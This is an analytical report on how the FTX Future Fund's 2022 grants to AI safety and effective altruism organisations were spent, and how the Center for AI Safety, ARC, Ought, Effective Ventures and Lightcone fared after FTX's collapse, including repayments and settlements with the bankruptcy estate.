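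The last five grants went to individuals and ranged from $28,000 to $50,000. They totaled $187,000, less than 2% of the money for direct hazard work.

Almost all of this was technical research. The fund also paid for AI policy work, but the only large public grant with AI policy in its description was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for three years' work on AI policy and high-skill immigration. The description doesn't divide the money between the two subjects, so the grant is under "everything else". Counting all of it would raise the total for direct hazard work to $11.4 million.

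### Training and outreach

The largest AI training grant was $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, which planned to teach up to 100 students about machine learning and its safety problems over nine weeks. With a full class, that is $4,900 a student. At that price, the $5 million for Ought would have trained about 1,000 people, though there were probably not that many suitable students, and the field probably could not have employed them all afterwards.

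The Future Fund gave AI Safety Camp $290,000 towards its two directors' salaries and the costs of its in-person camp. AI Safety Support received $200,000 for coaching, events and research training, and Apart Research received $95,000 to set up a platform for sharing research ideas and bringing newcomers into the field. Brian Christian received $300,000 to finish a book on human values and what they imply for AI alignment. The book grant is in this class because a book mainly informs people, though writing one also takes research.

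These sums were small compared with what the fund spent on general capacity. Four grants made up 84% of that spending: $15 million to Longview, $13.94 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship and $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had an office for effective altruist organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism could use its grant for any of its work, but the activities listed in the grant description are all capacity-building.

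The other 28 general grants totaled $6.6 million and varied widely in purpose. Non-trivial Pursuits received $1 million to help students plan careers working on major world problems, and a prize for blog posts about effective altruism and longtermism received $900,000. Another $400,000 paid for animated videos by Rational Animations, and $350,000 went toward encouraging professional athletes to give more to charity. A group in Zurich got $52,000 to rent and furnish an office for a year. Some of these projects might bring people into AI safety, but it would be hard to trace how many.

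### Research or capacity?

Among grants specifically about AI, direct hazard work received almost six times as much as capacity-building. If grants for general capacity are included, capacity-building received more than four times as much as direct hazard work. Both comparisons depend on a few large grants, so they should be repeated without the largest.

| Grants included | Direct hazard work | Capacity-building |
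|---|---|---|
| AI only | $10.4M | $1.8M |
| AI only, without Ought | $5.4M | $1.8M |
| AI and general | $10.4M | $44.3M |
| AI and general, without Longview | $10.4M | $29.3M |
| AI and general, without Longview or Ought | $5.4M | $29.3M |
| AI and general, without Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism or Atlas | $10.4M | $10.4M |

There is a good case for leaving out Longview's $15 million, because Longview planned to regrant it and some could have funded direct work on other dangers, such as nuclear war. Without that grant, capacity-building still leads by nearly three to one. The two sides become equal only after also removing the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Atlas Fellowship, and there is no similar reason to exclude either of them.

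Counting every dollar of general capacity funding as help for AI work overstates that help, since a student group may produce a vaccine researcher or a donor to malaria charities. Direct hazard work received $8.7 million more than AI-specific capacity, a gap equal to about 20% of the general total. So if more than about a fifth of the general money helped AI work, capacity-building received more than direct hazard work. Excluding Longview raises that threshold to a little under a third.

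Nobody knows the share. A fifth seems plausible for the Centre for Effective Altruism, since AI risk was already one of the movement's main concerns, and Lightcone's share was probably higher because LessWrong is a major venue for discussing AI alignment. A fifth is less plausible for the campaign among athletes. Capacity-building probably did receive more of the money that mattered to AI safety, but this is much less certain than a four-to-one lead suggests.

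Ought's grant is hard to classify for a different reason. Other researchers could use its tool, Elicit, in their later work, which would normally count as capacity. The grant is listed under direct hazard work because the fund said the project would help reduce alignment risk, among other things. Someone who sees Elicit mainly as a product for researchers could reasonably move the grant to AI-specific capacity. Direct hazard work would then total $5.4 million and AI-specific capacity $6.8 million, so research would no longer be the largest category even among the AI grants.

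The small grants to individuals are also hard to classify. Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing costs for alignment research, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. These grants are listed under direct hazard work because their descriptions mention only research, but in its June update the fund gave both as examples of "talent development and career transition grants". Such a grant can produce a paper, a trained researcher, both or neither. Reclassifying all five individual grants would move only $187,000, but it would considerably change a count of people in each category, since each grant was most of someone's income for a few months.

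### The fund's view of its community-building

In early May 2022, some effective altruists worried about lavish spending on community-building and blamed FTX's money. Beckstead replied that the fund had not done much community-building, and only very recently, and that the spending people were complaining about seemed to come mostly from other funders. He didn't say whether the spending was excessive, partly because he wasn't sure which grants people meant. He added that the fund had become more careful with community-building grants after hearing criticism.

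Seven weeks later, the fund published figures showing effective altruism as its largest category by money. The public list doesn't include approval dates for each grant, so it is hard to tell whether Beckstead's statement was wrong or soon went out of date. His "not much" may have been fair if staff approved the $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism after 10 May, but it was a poor description if they approved it earlier, because that one grant was larger than everything regrantors had given to AI by June.

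He may also have been comparing the fund with Open Philanthropy, which had supported the movement for years. That would explain his point about who the main funder was, but the fund could have given less than Open Philanthropy and still given a lot.

The June update also asked people in effective altruism to propose work that was "less meta and more object-level". In the movement's jargon, meta work supports other work, such as by recruiting or advising people, and object-level work deals with a problem directly. By then, staff had put about a third of their own grant money into the effective altruism category. The fund could support a few established groups that run conferences and student programmes and still want new proposals for direct work, but an applicant who read only the request might have misunderstood where most of the movement's money from the fund was going.

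### Missing grants

The list covers 112 grants, but the fund had already made 262 by June. It is fairly complete for AI grants from the open call. Twelve entries appear to be such grants, totaling $4.9 million, and the fund reported 15 totaling $5 million. The list includes only about 20 of the 60 AI regrants, but these include the one to Ought and account for about $7.5 million of the $11 million regranted for AI.

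Many of the missing regrants were probably very small. The list omits all the regrants of $20,000 or less to university students, which were mainly for AI safety. Adding them would hardly change the total amounts, but it would show that an AI grantee was much more likely to be a student with a few thousand dollars for the summer than a professor with half a million.

Some larger grants are missing as well. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and safe, received $1.25 million for research, perhaps after July. Including this grant would raise the total for direct hazard work to about $11.7 million. The list also changed over time. A forum member noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship was on the fund's website at the end of August but later disappeared.

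The most important gap for AI is the single staff-led grant of about $5 million, which seems to be missing from the public list. The largest AI entry there outside regranting is Lionel Levine's $1.5 million, and the money for Ought can't be the missing grant because it was a regrant.

The best candidate is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It is not on the list, but FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to a court motion covered in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) places the payments between May and September 2022, which would fit a grant approved by June. The amounts don't match exactly, but the centre could have received the $5 million from staff and the rest through other grants.

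This evidence is circumstantial. The press reports describe transfers from FTX but don't identify a Future Fund grant, and the fund may have given its $5 million to someone else who preferred to stay anonymous.

If the centre did receive the $5 million grant, it would be hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes the centre's work as technical research and field-building, which means recruiting and training people for a new field. If the whole grant were counted as research, direct hazard work would total $15.4 million and AI-specific capacity $1.8 million. If it were all counted as capacity, the totals would be $10.4 million and $6.8 million. Direct hazard work would be the larger AI category either way, if Ought counts as research, and general capacity would still be far larger than either.

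### Awards and payments

The amounts on the public list are awards, and some were upper limits. In the June update, the awards were "up to" $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program and up to $250,000 for AI Impacts, but the public list omits "up to" for both. A programme that enrolled fewer students might have needed less.

Some awards were also meant to last for years. Claudia Shi's research assistants had funding for three years, as did the immigration and AI policy work at the Federation of American Scientists. The mathematician working with Kosoy had enough for 18 months to three years. By November 2022, a grantee with one of these awards could have been relying on money that had not arrived, depending on how the fund had scheduled the payments. Aaron Scher's $28,500 was for alignment research in Berkeley over the summer, which had ended by the time FTX failed.

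## Research organisations: the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and Ought

FTX entities paid or promised at least $12.75 million to the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Ought. The two centres won grants from Open Philanthropy in the month FTX failed, and Ought later moved its main project into a company that could raise money from investors. The collapse was easier for the two centres to survive because they had spent little of FTX's money by then, and so lost savings more than income.

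### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety opened in San Francisco in April 2022, shortly before FTX began paying it. It had five employees that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile based on the centre's tax return. It held a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which drew more than 140 papers. It also helped run the trojan detection contest that the Future Fund had backed, and 70 teams sent in more than 1,200 entries. Its third project was a fellowship for philosophers, who criticised existing ideas about AI risk and wrote their own papers.

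FTX probably provided about 98% of the Center for AI Safety's income in 2022. The centre took in $6.66 million that year, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers say FTX sent it at least $6.5 million. The share is an estimate from these two figures because the profile doesn't show how much of the income came from FTX.

This estimate assumes that the centre's 2022 income excluded the $5.16 million that Open Philanthropy awarded it that November. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile of the centre's funders, supports the assumption. It lists two 2023 grants, totalling $9,185,729, from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The total exactly matches the November award plus another from April 2023, so both payments seem to have arrived in 2023. A charity can record a promised grant before receiving the money, but the centre's 2022 income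 of $6.66 million was too small to include both the November award and FTX's $6.5 million.

The centre spent only $816,760 in 2022. Even if all of that came from FTX, at least $5.68 million of FTX's money, or 87%, was unspent at the end of the year. The centre had enough cash to keep working, but the estate might demand most of it.

Because so little of the money had gone out, it is hard to say which part of the centre's work it supported. Most of the centre's main activities in 2022 were field-building. The workshop brought researchers together, and the fellowship introduced philosophers to the subject, though the fellows also did research. The trojan contest was direct work on a hazard.

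Open Philanthropy paid for some of the same projects. According to its description of the grant, it gave the centre $1.433 million for the philosophy fellowship, a workshop on making AI systems harder to fool and prizes for safety contests at NeurIPS in 2022. This money doesn't fit into the centre's 2022 income either. It may have arrived later and covered costs that FTX's money would otherwise have covered.

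The Center for AI Safety listed advocacy alongside research and field-building in *AISN #28* (2023), its newsletter reviewing the year.

### The estate's request for records

The FTX estate wanted to know what the Center for AI Safety had received. According to a court filing quoted by PYMNTS, the two sides spoke by phone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but the centre refused to provide an accounting voluntarily. On 25 October the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena. The estate sought information about the payments and any contracts, Bloomberg Law reported.

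At this stage the estate was asking for records and had not sued for repayment. The records would help it decide whether to sue, because the dates, the contracts and which company paid all affect a clawback claim. A charity in this position has a reason to refuse, because the records could be used as evidence against it. Refusing also had a downside for the centre, because the dispute reached the press and linked the centre's name with Bankman-Fried's in a year when it was campaigning for AI regulation.

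It is unclear how the court ruled or whether the centre repaid anything. The sum was large enough to interest the estate, which by May 2024 had collected an average of less than $1.4 million from each non-profit that paid without a lawsuit. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, reported that the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, as its deadline arrived, including several against political committees and non-profits. The estate may have sued the centre then, settled with it privately or dropped the matter.

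The centre's tax return indicates that it had not recorded the FTX money as a debt. At the end of 2022 it had assets of $5.94 million, and since its founding it had taken in $5.84 million more than it had spent. The difference of about $100,000 is roughly the most it can have listed as debts. The US tax authority received the return on 15 November 2023, three weeks after the estate went to court. But the centre may still have expected to repay some of the money. Accounting rules generally require an organisation to record a disputed claim as a debt only when a loss is probable and it can estimate the amount.

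### From FTX to Open Philanthropy to many donors

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy granted the centre $5.16 million, 79% of what FTX is known to have paid it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* gives the grant's purpose as general support. At the centre's average rate of spending since April, the money would have lasted almost five years. Open Philanthropy must have expected the centre to grow, because it gave another $4.03 million for general support in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*.

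In October 2023 Open Philanthropy ended its support for the centre with a $1.87 million "exit grant", which it expected to cover about a year of operations. The estate filed its motion the same month, but there is no evidence that the dispute was the reason. Including the exit grant and the money for the fellowship, Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $12.5 million, nearly twice FTX's $6.5 million.

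Other donors were available by the time of the exit, which could otherwise have caused a second funding crisis for the centre. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million across 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable. In 2024 Georgetown University gave about $361,000, OpenAI's foundation $333,333 and the charity behind Manifund about $190,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave the centre $1.1 million and its political arm $1.6 million.

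Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another profile drawn from tax filings, puts the centre's 2024 revenue at $10.2 million and its operating budget at $7.2 million. That budget is almost nine times what the centre spent in its first, partial year. No single funder provided half of its revenue.

This is much safer than depending on FTX for nearly everything, though the funding may be less diverse than it looks. Impala lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust as major funders. Both manage accounts from which wealthy people direct donations, so their names don't show who chose to give the money, and one person could have given through both.

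The centre's finances in 2026 are harder to see because tax returns come out so late. The tax authority received the centre's 2022 return nearly eleven months after the year ended.

### ARC returns its grant

ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022. It looks for alignment methods that developers could use on existing AI systems and that would still work on more capable ones. Its best-known research problem is "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to get a model to report what it has learned. The Future Fund also gave $100,000 for a contest in which high school and college students worked on this problem.

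FTX's grant was nearly five times the $265,000 that ARC received from Open Philanthropy in March 2022, so it was probably a large part of ARC's income that year, although ARC's total budget is unclear.

After the collapse, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it would return the whole grant. According to its *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required its return. ARC planned to set the money aside until it could find a responsible way to return it. It also said it might change its mind if the facts changed, for instance if customers unexpectedly got all their money back.

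ARC called this a "particularly straightforward decision" because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who would fill the gap. It thought the moral question was more complex for groups that were less able to raise more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. A student who had lived on a summer grant would have had to repay it from personal savings, and might not have had any.

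In 2024 ARC reported that it had returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate. It did not say how much those expenses were.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded ARC $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. The FTX grant was for the same amount, though Open Philanthropy did not describe its own grant as a replacement. If it was one, ARC could return FTX's money without losing any funding, but the field as a whole had $1.25 million less for other projects.

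That is a real loss, but it shouldn't all be attributed to ARC's scruples. The estate might have recovered some of the money anyway, and ARC might have spent more on lawyers while fighting to keep it. If the money belonged to FTX's customers, the usefulness of alignment research also did not justify keeping it.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups, also returned all its FTX funds, though less voluntarily, through settlement proceedings with the estate.

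### The evaluation team becomes METR

ARC also had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The team later became METR, a separate non-profit, and raised far more than ARC had given back. METR's revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million, almost all of it from donations, and it spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its net assets at the end of the year equalled its surplus for the year, which suggests that it began 2024 with no net assets and that this was its first year of separate accounts.

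METR's income shows that donors were willing to fund direct hazard work by 2024. It is weak evidence of how easily ARC could have replaced FTX's funding in 2022, because the success of ChatGPT had since brought AI risk to many more people's attention. As of late 2024, METR had received no recent funding from Open Philanthropy, so it had not simply replaced one large funder with the other. Its costs were also rising, because testing larger models takes more computing power.

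### Ought becomes a company's shareholder

Ought studied how people could hand over open-ended thinking to AI systems. By July 2022 its known funding included the Future Fund's $5 million for Elicit, more than $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from EA Funds. The Future Fund's award was about 56% of that total, and it may have been a larger share of Ought's 2022 budget because the other grants covered several years.

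It is uncertain how much of the $5 million FTX paid. According to accounts from that summer, Ought received all of it, but these may be based only on the fund's announcement of the award. If any instalments were still due in November, Ought would have lost them.

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. Ought sold Elicit its intellectual property and received shares in the company in return, and most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit (Ought, 2023). Elicit had raised $9 million by then, nearly twice the Future Fund's award.

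A sale like this needs care, because a charity could sell valuable property to its own former staff for too little. Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, the three directors with no stake in the new company, made the decision with advice from non-profit lawyers and an independent valuation. They thought the company could raise money and grow, and that Ought's shares in it made the sale financially sensible for the charity as well.

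Elicit could now raise money from investors, while Ought would do very little for several years. If Elicit made enough money for its investors, Ought might start work again. Some of the money donors had given Ought for research had, in effect, helped build a company in which Ought now owned a stake.

Ought's board did not mention FTX when it explained the sale. Losing a donor that had provided more than half of Ought's known funding would have been a good reason to look for investors, but researchers could already use Elicit, and it might have become a company anyway.

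Whether Ought's alignment work survived is also debatable. Elicit kept Ought's mission of using progress in machine learning to help people find good answers to hard questions, but a company can do that by selling a good research tool, even if its methods for checking an AI system's reasoning would fail on a more capable system. The product survived, but the case for counting it as direct work on AI risk weakened once it had to make money.

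### Why they found new money

All three organisations replaced most or all of FTX's money within ten months, though the new money came on different terms.

| Organisation | Open Philanthropy's earlier support | First large sum after FTX failed | Size compared with FTX's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | None clearly dated before November 2022 | $5.16M grant, November 2022 | 79% |
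| ARC | $265,000 | $1.25M grant over two years, November 2022 | 100% |
| Ought | More than $3.1M | $9M raised by Elicit, by September 2023 | 180% |

The Center for AI Safety received the largest grant even though it had mostly done field-building in 2022, so direct work on hazards does not seem to have been the deciding factor in funding. Ought's project, Elicit, could sell a product, an advantage that had little to do with AI risk. ARC's theoretical research had no obvious customers.

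Ties to Open Philanthropy better explain how quickly the two centres got grants. Open Philanthropy had paused most of its new longtermist commitments that month, so it had either started considering these grants before the pause or made exceptions to it. An applicant it was already considering would have had a large advantage over an unknown one that applied after the collapse. Open Philanthropy knew ARC from the March grant. It is less clear how well it knew the Center for AI Safety, which was seven months old.

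Reputation probably helped too, but it is hard to separate from personal ties in such a small field. Christiano, for example, founded ARC and was a director of Ought. Funders who respected his judgment had a reason to take both organisations seriously, and many probably also knew him.

The two centres also had more time because they still had unspent money. ARC could set its grant aside without closing projects, and the Center for AI Safety had enough in the bank to pay salaries for months, though it might eventually have to repay the money. A group that had spent its first instalment and was waiting for the next had to find a new donor before the next payday.

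### Researchers without an organisation behind them

The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that at least 20 researchers at leading universities, across all subjects, had won Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. Many university researchers did direct hazard work without an organisation that could raise general funds. There is little sign that those who lost money recovered as quickly as ARC did, which suggests that donors were not rushing to rescue research of every kind, though some researchers may have found money without announcing it.

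Projects at universities can also end unnoticed. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps their salary and may not hire the next student. A doctoral student can move to a funded subject. Neither decision would normally appear in a tax return or a press release, so the lack of well-known closures is weak evidence that research projects survived.

Of the three organisations, Ought came closest to closing. It still existed after September 2023, but it had few staff and little to do. It would count as a loss in a tally of research non-profits, although its staff and Elicit's users moved successfully.

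The effects of Claudia Shi's three-year grant at Columbia would be even harder to trace. If the later instalments never came, the result might have been one fewer research assistant in 2024.

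## Movement and infrastructure organisations: the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone

Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure had already spent most of its FTX money. It paid the estate $1.7 million to settle a lawsuit and now depends heavily on public appeals.

Both organisations mostly do general capacity-building, such as running conferences, websites and offices. This work depends on people wanting to take part, so a scandal might hurt it more than it would hurt a research group that lost the same amount of money. To test this idea, it helps to separate four losses: money FTX promised and never paid, money the organisation gave back, legal costs, and damage to reputation.

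### Effective Ventures repays everything

The Centre for Effective Altruism could spend the Future Fund's $13.94 million on any of its work, including its EA Global conferences, student groups and websites such as the EA Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) gives a rough estimate of $6 million a year for the conferences between 2020 and early 2023. At that rate, the grant could have paid for more than two years of them.

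These programmes also brought people into AI safety. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people whose work on catastrophic risks it thought promising and asked what had helped them most. About 90 answers named university groups and about 70 named the conferences. The survey went only to people who had stayed, so it provides little evidence about those whom the same programmes put off.

In 2022 the centre was a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the UK and the US, and not a separate legal entity. Their other projects included 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The two charities were the legal recipients of FTX's money for all these projects, so they bore the risk of clawback.

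Both charities settled. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gives the total as $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The announcement came after Bankman-Fried's conviction in November 2023, and the press had reported it by January 2024. According to a Charity Commission statement quoted in habryka's thread, the UK charity paid $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million for the US charity.

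The repayment was unusually large. By May 2024 the estate had collected $70 million from non-profits out of court. If that total includes the repayment from Effective Ventures, its two charities paid 38% of it.

The projects did not have to find the settlement money. Effective Ventures said that all of it came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported it. The charities also promised not to use new donations for it. Some of FTX's money was presumably still unspent, and a donor probably replaced what the projects had spent. People on the forum guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy, but Effective Ventures did not name anyone.

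So the $26.8 million overstates the loss to the projects, though not necessarily the loss to the wider movement. A donor who gave $10 million towards the settlement had $10 million less for other grants.

It is unclear how much of its $13.94 million grant the centre received. The two charities received enough from FTX to have included the whole grant, which would have been 52% of the total, but they didn't publish a breakdown by project. If FTX had agreed to pay in instalments, some may have been due after November 2022.

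### The investigations and the break-up

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures withheld further details, saying that publishing them could expose people who had spoken in confidence and weaken its legal position. Those reasons are fair, but without the details outsiders could not judge whether anyone had missed warning signs.

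In the UK, the Charity Commission opened its own inquiry, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. The commission said it took no part in the settlement talks and learned of the UK charity's decision afterwards.

Along with the settlement, Effective Ventures announced that it would break itself up. The centre, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the other projects would become independent legal entities over the next one to two years, each with its own leadership and board. Sharing a parent had made it easier to start new projects, but it also exposed them all to one donor's bankruptcy. Separate charities would limit that danger, but each would have to manage its own governance and administration.

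Readers asked whether Effective Ventures would still exist afterwards. Zachary Robinson, who announced the plan and was about to take a new role at the centre, expected any remaining body to be minimal and to no longer sponsor multiple projects.

The effect on the centre's own budget is hard to isolate, because in these years it was part of a larger charity whose settlement covered every project. By December 2025 it was taking over the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to groups that support the movement. This suggests that the centre did not simply shrink and was not in serious financial trouble by then, though it could still have cut its conferences or student programmes earlier.

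80,000 Hours grew from spending roughly $6 million a year between 2020 and early 2023 to an annual budget of about $15 million by late 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. The scandal evidently did not stop it from raising money, even though it had the same legal parent as the centre and was closely associated with effective altruism.

### What Lightcone did with FTX's money

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, put its grants from FTX at around $4 million, about twice the $2 million on the Future Fund's public list. Most of the money went on Lightcone's offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. FTX also covered a $1 million deposit when Lightcone was buying a hotel.

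The Berkeley offices opened in August 2021 for people working on AI and other catastrophic risks. They cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Adding an estimated $75,000 a year for Lightcone's staff brings the total to roughly $1.4 million a year. Perhaps 500 to 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and people who came only for parties.

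Lightcone decided in early 2023 to close the offices by the end of March. It had planned to move them to the hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, but Habryka chose to close them instead so that Lightcone could reconsider its relationship with the people it served. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces messages from 26 January in which he and a colleague, Ben, gave their reasons.

Ben thought Lightcone could do something more valuable with its time. Habryka had a more basic doubt about whether supporting these people improved the world at all. Much alignment research looked to him suspiciously like research that makes AI more capable, and people worried about AI had driven much of the progress towards it. If that was true, an office that helped the whole field get more done could be harmful. Bankman-Fried also came up in the discussion, since he would probably have been welcome to work from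 the offices had they existed five years earlier.

Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023, after paying for its building work, and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. None of the reasons above was about running out of money, but saving $1.4 million a year must have made closing the offices easier, whatever the main reason was. The FTX scandal probably contributed both by removing a donor and by making Habryka doubt the community that had trusted Bankman-Fried.

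### The estate sues Lightcone

Like the centre, Lightcone had a legal parent, the Center for Applied Rationality. The estate wrote to it in 2023 and at first received no reply. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and he recalls that all of them advised him to wait. He later thought this advice was probably a mistake.

Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5% of its FTX grants. Habryka said this was more than Lightcone had left unspent or uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and sued in 2024 for $5 million. Its complaint also named a separate corporation that Habryka had set up for future projects, which had so far done little more than receive a $50 deposit.

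The disputed $5 million included the hotel deposit, which Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and the company holding the deposit should then have returned it to FTX. A week later FTX was bankrupt and Habryka's contacts there were gone. That company apparently still had the money when the estate sued Lightcone for it.

Habryka argued that bankruptcy law treats charities unfairly when they have already spent a donor's money on the work it was meant for. A commenter disagreed in this case, because FTX had made all the payments within about seven months. The commenter argued that if charities could always keep such gifts, the owners of a failing company could give away what it owed its creditors, and added that Lightcone's programmes had received some benefit from the money, while FTX's victims had received nothing for it.

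Lightcone had settled for $1.7 million by late 2024. It said this was around half of what FTX had given it, and that legal fees had taken another 15%, which would be $500,000 to $600,000. That left Lightcone with about a third of the value of its grants.

Lightcone didn't have $1.7 million either. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy in 2023 for money to repay FTX's creditors, but it had declined. Jaan Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, paid for the settlement instead. They treated $1.29 million of it as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to that amount. The other $410,000 was in effect a gift, but the settlement over Lightcone's 2022 grants would still reduce its income for years.

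### Three public appeals

Lightcone's annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million, and the organisation began asking the public for much of the $3 million. Its first appeal, habryka's *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, appeared in June 2023 and said that funding had been tight since FTX's collapse.

| Appeal | Amount sought | What came in |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $3M to $6M | At least $2.15M from four named donors during 2023 |
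| Late 2024 | $3M | Just over $2M by the end of the appeal |
| December 2025 | $2M to continue as before, with a target of $3M | $1.46M through one donation site by June 2026 |

The cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023. Smaller donors also contributed, including a reader who gave $1,000 in 2024 and said he had lost more than $10,000 in the FTX collapse before the worry about clawbacks began.

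Mortgage costs made the shortfalls more dangerous. Lightcone had bought the hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million on renovating it and reopened it as a conference campus called Lighthaven. Interest on the mortgage is $1 million a year. Lightcone postponed its 2024 payment to 2025 and made it with help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Without that help, it would have borrowed against a neighbouring building.

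In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure had enough money in the bank for less than a month. It said that it would probably shut down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 it had raised slightly more than that on a single donation site, according to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Some donors gave in other ways, so the total was probably higher.

### Which loss was largest

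| Loss | Effective Ventures | Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid promises | Unclear; up to $13.94M on the centre's listed grant | None known |
| Money returned | $26.8M | $1.7M |
| Legal costs | Not published | $0.5M to $0.6M |
| Damage to reputation | No reliable price | Possibly several million dollars |

The money Effective Ventures returned was clearly its largest measurable loss. It was almost twice the centre's entire listed grant, so it exceeded any part of that grant that FTX left unpaid. Only enormous legal costs would have come close.

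Whether Lightcone's largest loss can be attributed to FTX's collapse depends on how much of its later trouble came from damage to its reputation. Open Philanthropy, once one of Lightcone's main funders, ended its support because its own main backer, Good Ventures, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone attributed this to concern for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation and said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

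Lightcone said that, "extremely roughly", two-thirds of its 2022 funding sources had disappeared, meaning FTX and Open Philanthropy. If each had provided a third of an $8 million budget, losing Open Philanthropy cost Lightcone about $2.7 million a year, more than the settlement and the legal fees combined.

It is debatable how much of this was due to FTX. Good Ventures objected to a whole area of work, building up the community around LessWrong, and might have done so without the bankruptcy. But if FTX was responsible for more than about a fifth of the money lost over three years, the reputational damage cost Lightcone more than the settlement did.

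The four categories also leave out money that FTX had not promised but would probably have given. At FTX's 2022 rate, Lightcone would have received about $4 million a year, half its budget. This was probably a bigger loss than any of the four. But Lightcone had no claim to the money, and in hindsight much of it would have been other people's.

### Did a damaged name hurt capacity-building more?

Lightcone noticed that traffic and activity fell across almost everything connected with effective altruism after FTX's collapse. The FTX estate's lawsuit against Lightcone also disrupted new work. Habryka had wanted to create a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024, but thought Lightcone would be a particularly bad home for a new project while it was being sued. The Alignment Research Center, by contrast, returned its whole grant, and Open Philanthropy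 awarded it the same amount in the month FTX failed.

The lawsuit brought Lightcone other bad publicity. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* repeated a Guardian report that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at conferences at the venue. This could put off donors who didn't care about FTX, so it is hard to say which scandal cost Lightcone support.

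But as far as Habryka could tell, activity fell much less at LessWrong than at 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum, which had closer ties to effective altruism. This suggests that how closely people associated an organisation with the movement mattered more than whether it did research or built capacity. That explanation is incomplete, though, because 80,000 Hours has since more than doubled its budget.

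Use of LessWrong and Lighthaven has recovered too. LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in 2024, according to Google Analytics, but Lightcone warned that automated AI visitors had probably doubled the apparent increase, which would make the real rise about 50%. Lighthaven had its busiest year. More than 600 people came to LessOnline, Lightcone's conference for bloggers, and the campus took in $3.2 million, up from about $1.8 million in 2024.

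These figures may reflect interest in AI rather than forgiveness of effective altruism. Far more people were interested in AI by 2025, and Lightcone had helped to design the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. People may have come because of AI without thinking about the movement. For an organisation trying to attract readers and visitors, that interest can help almost as much as goodwill towards the movement.

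A simpler partial explanation for Lightcone's money troubles is that it owns a large building. Lightcone says FTX never directly funded Lighthaven but did encourage Lightcone to expand aggressively. Of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone used in 2025, about $1.4 million covered Lighthaven's deficit and the postponed interest. A research group that loses a donor can hire fewer people, but Lightcone still owed its lender $1 million a year.

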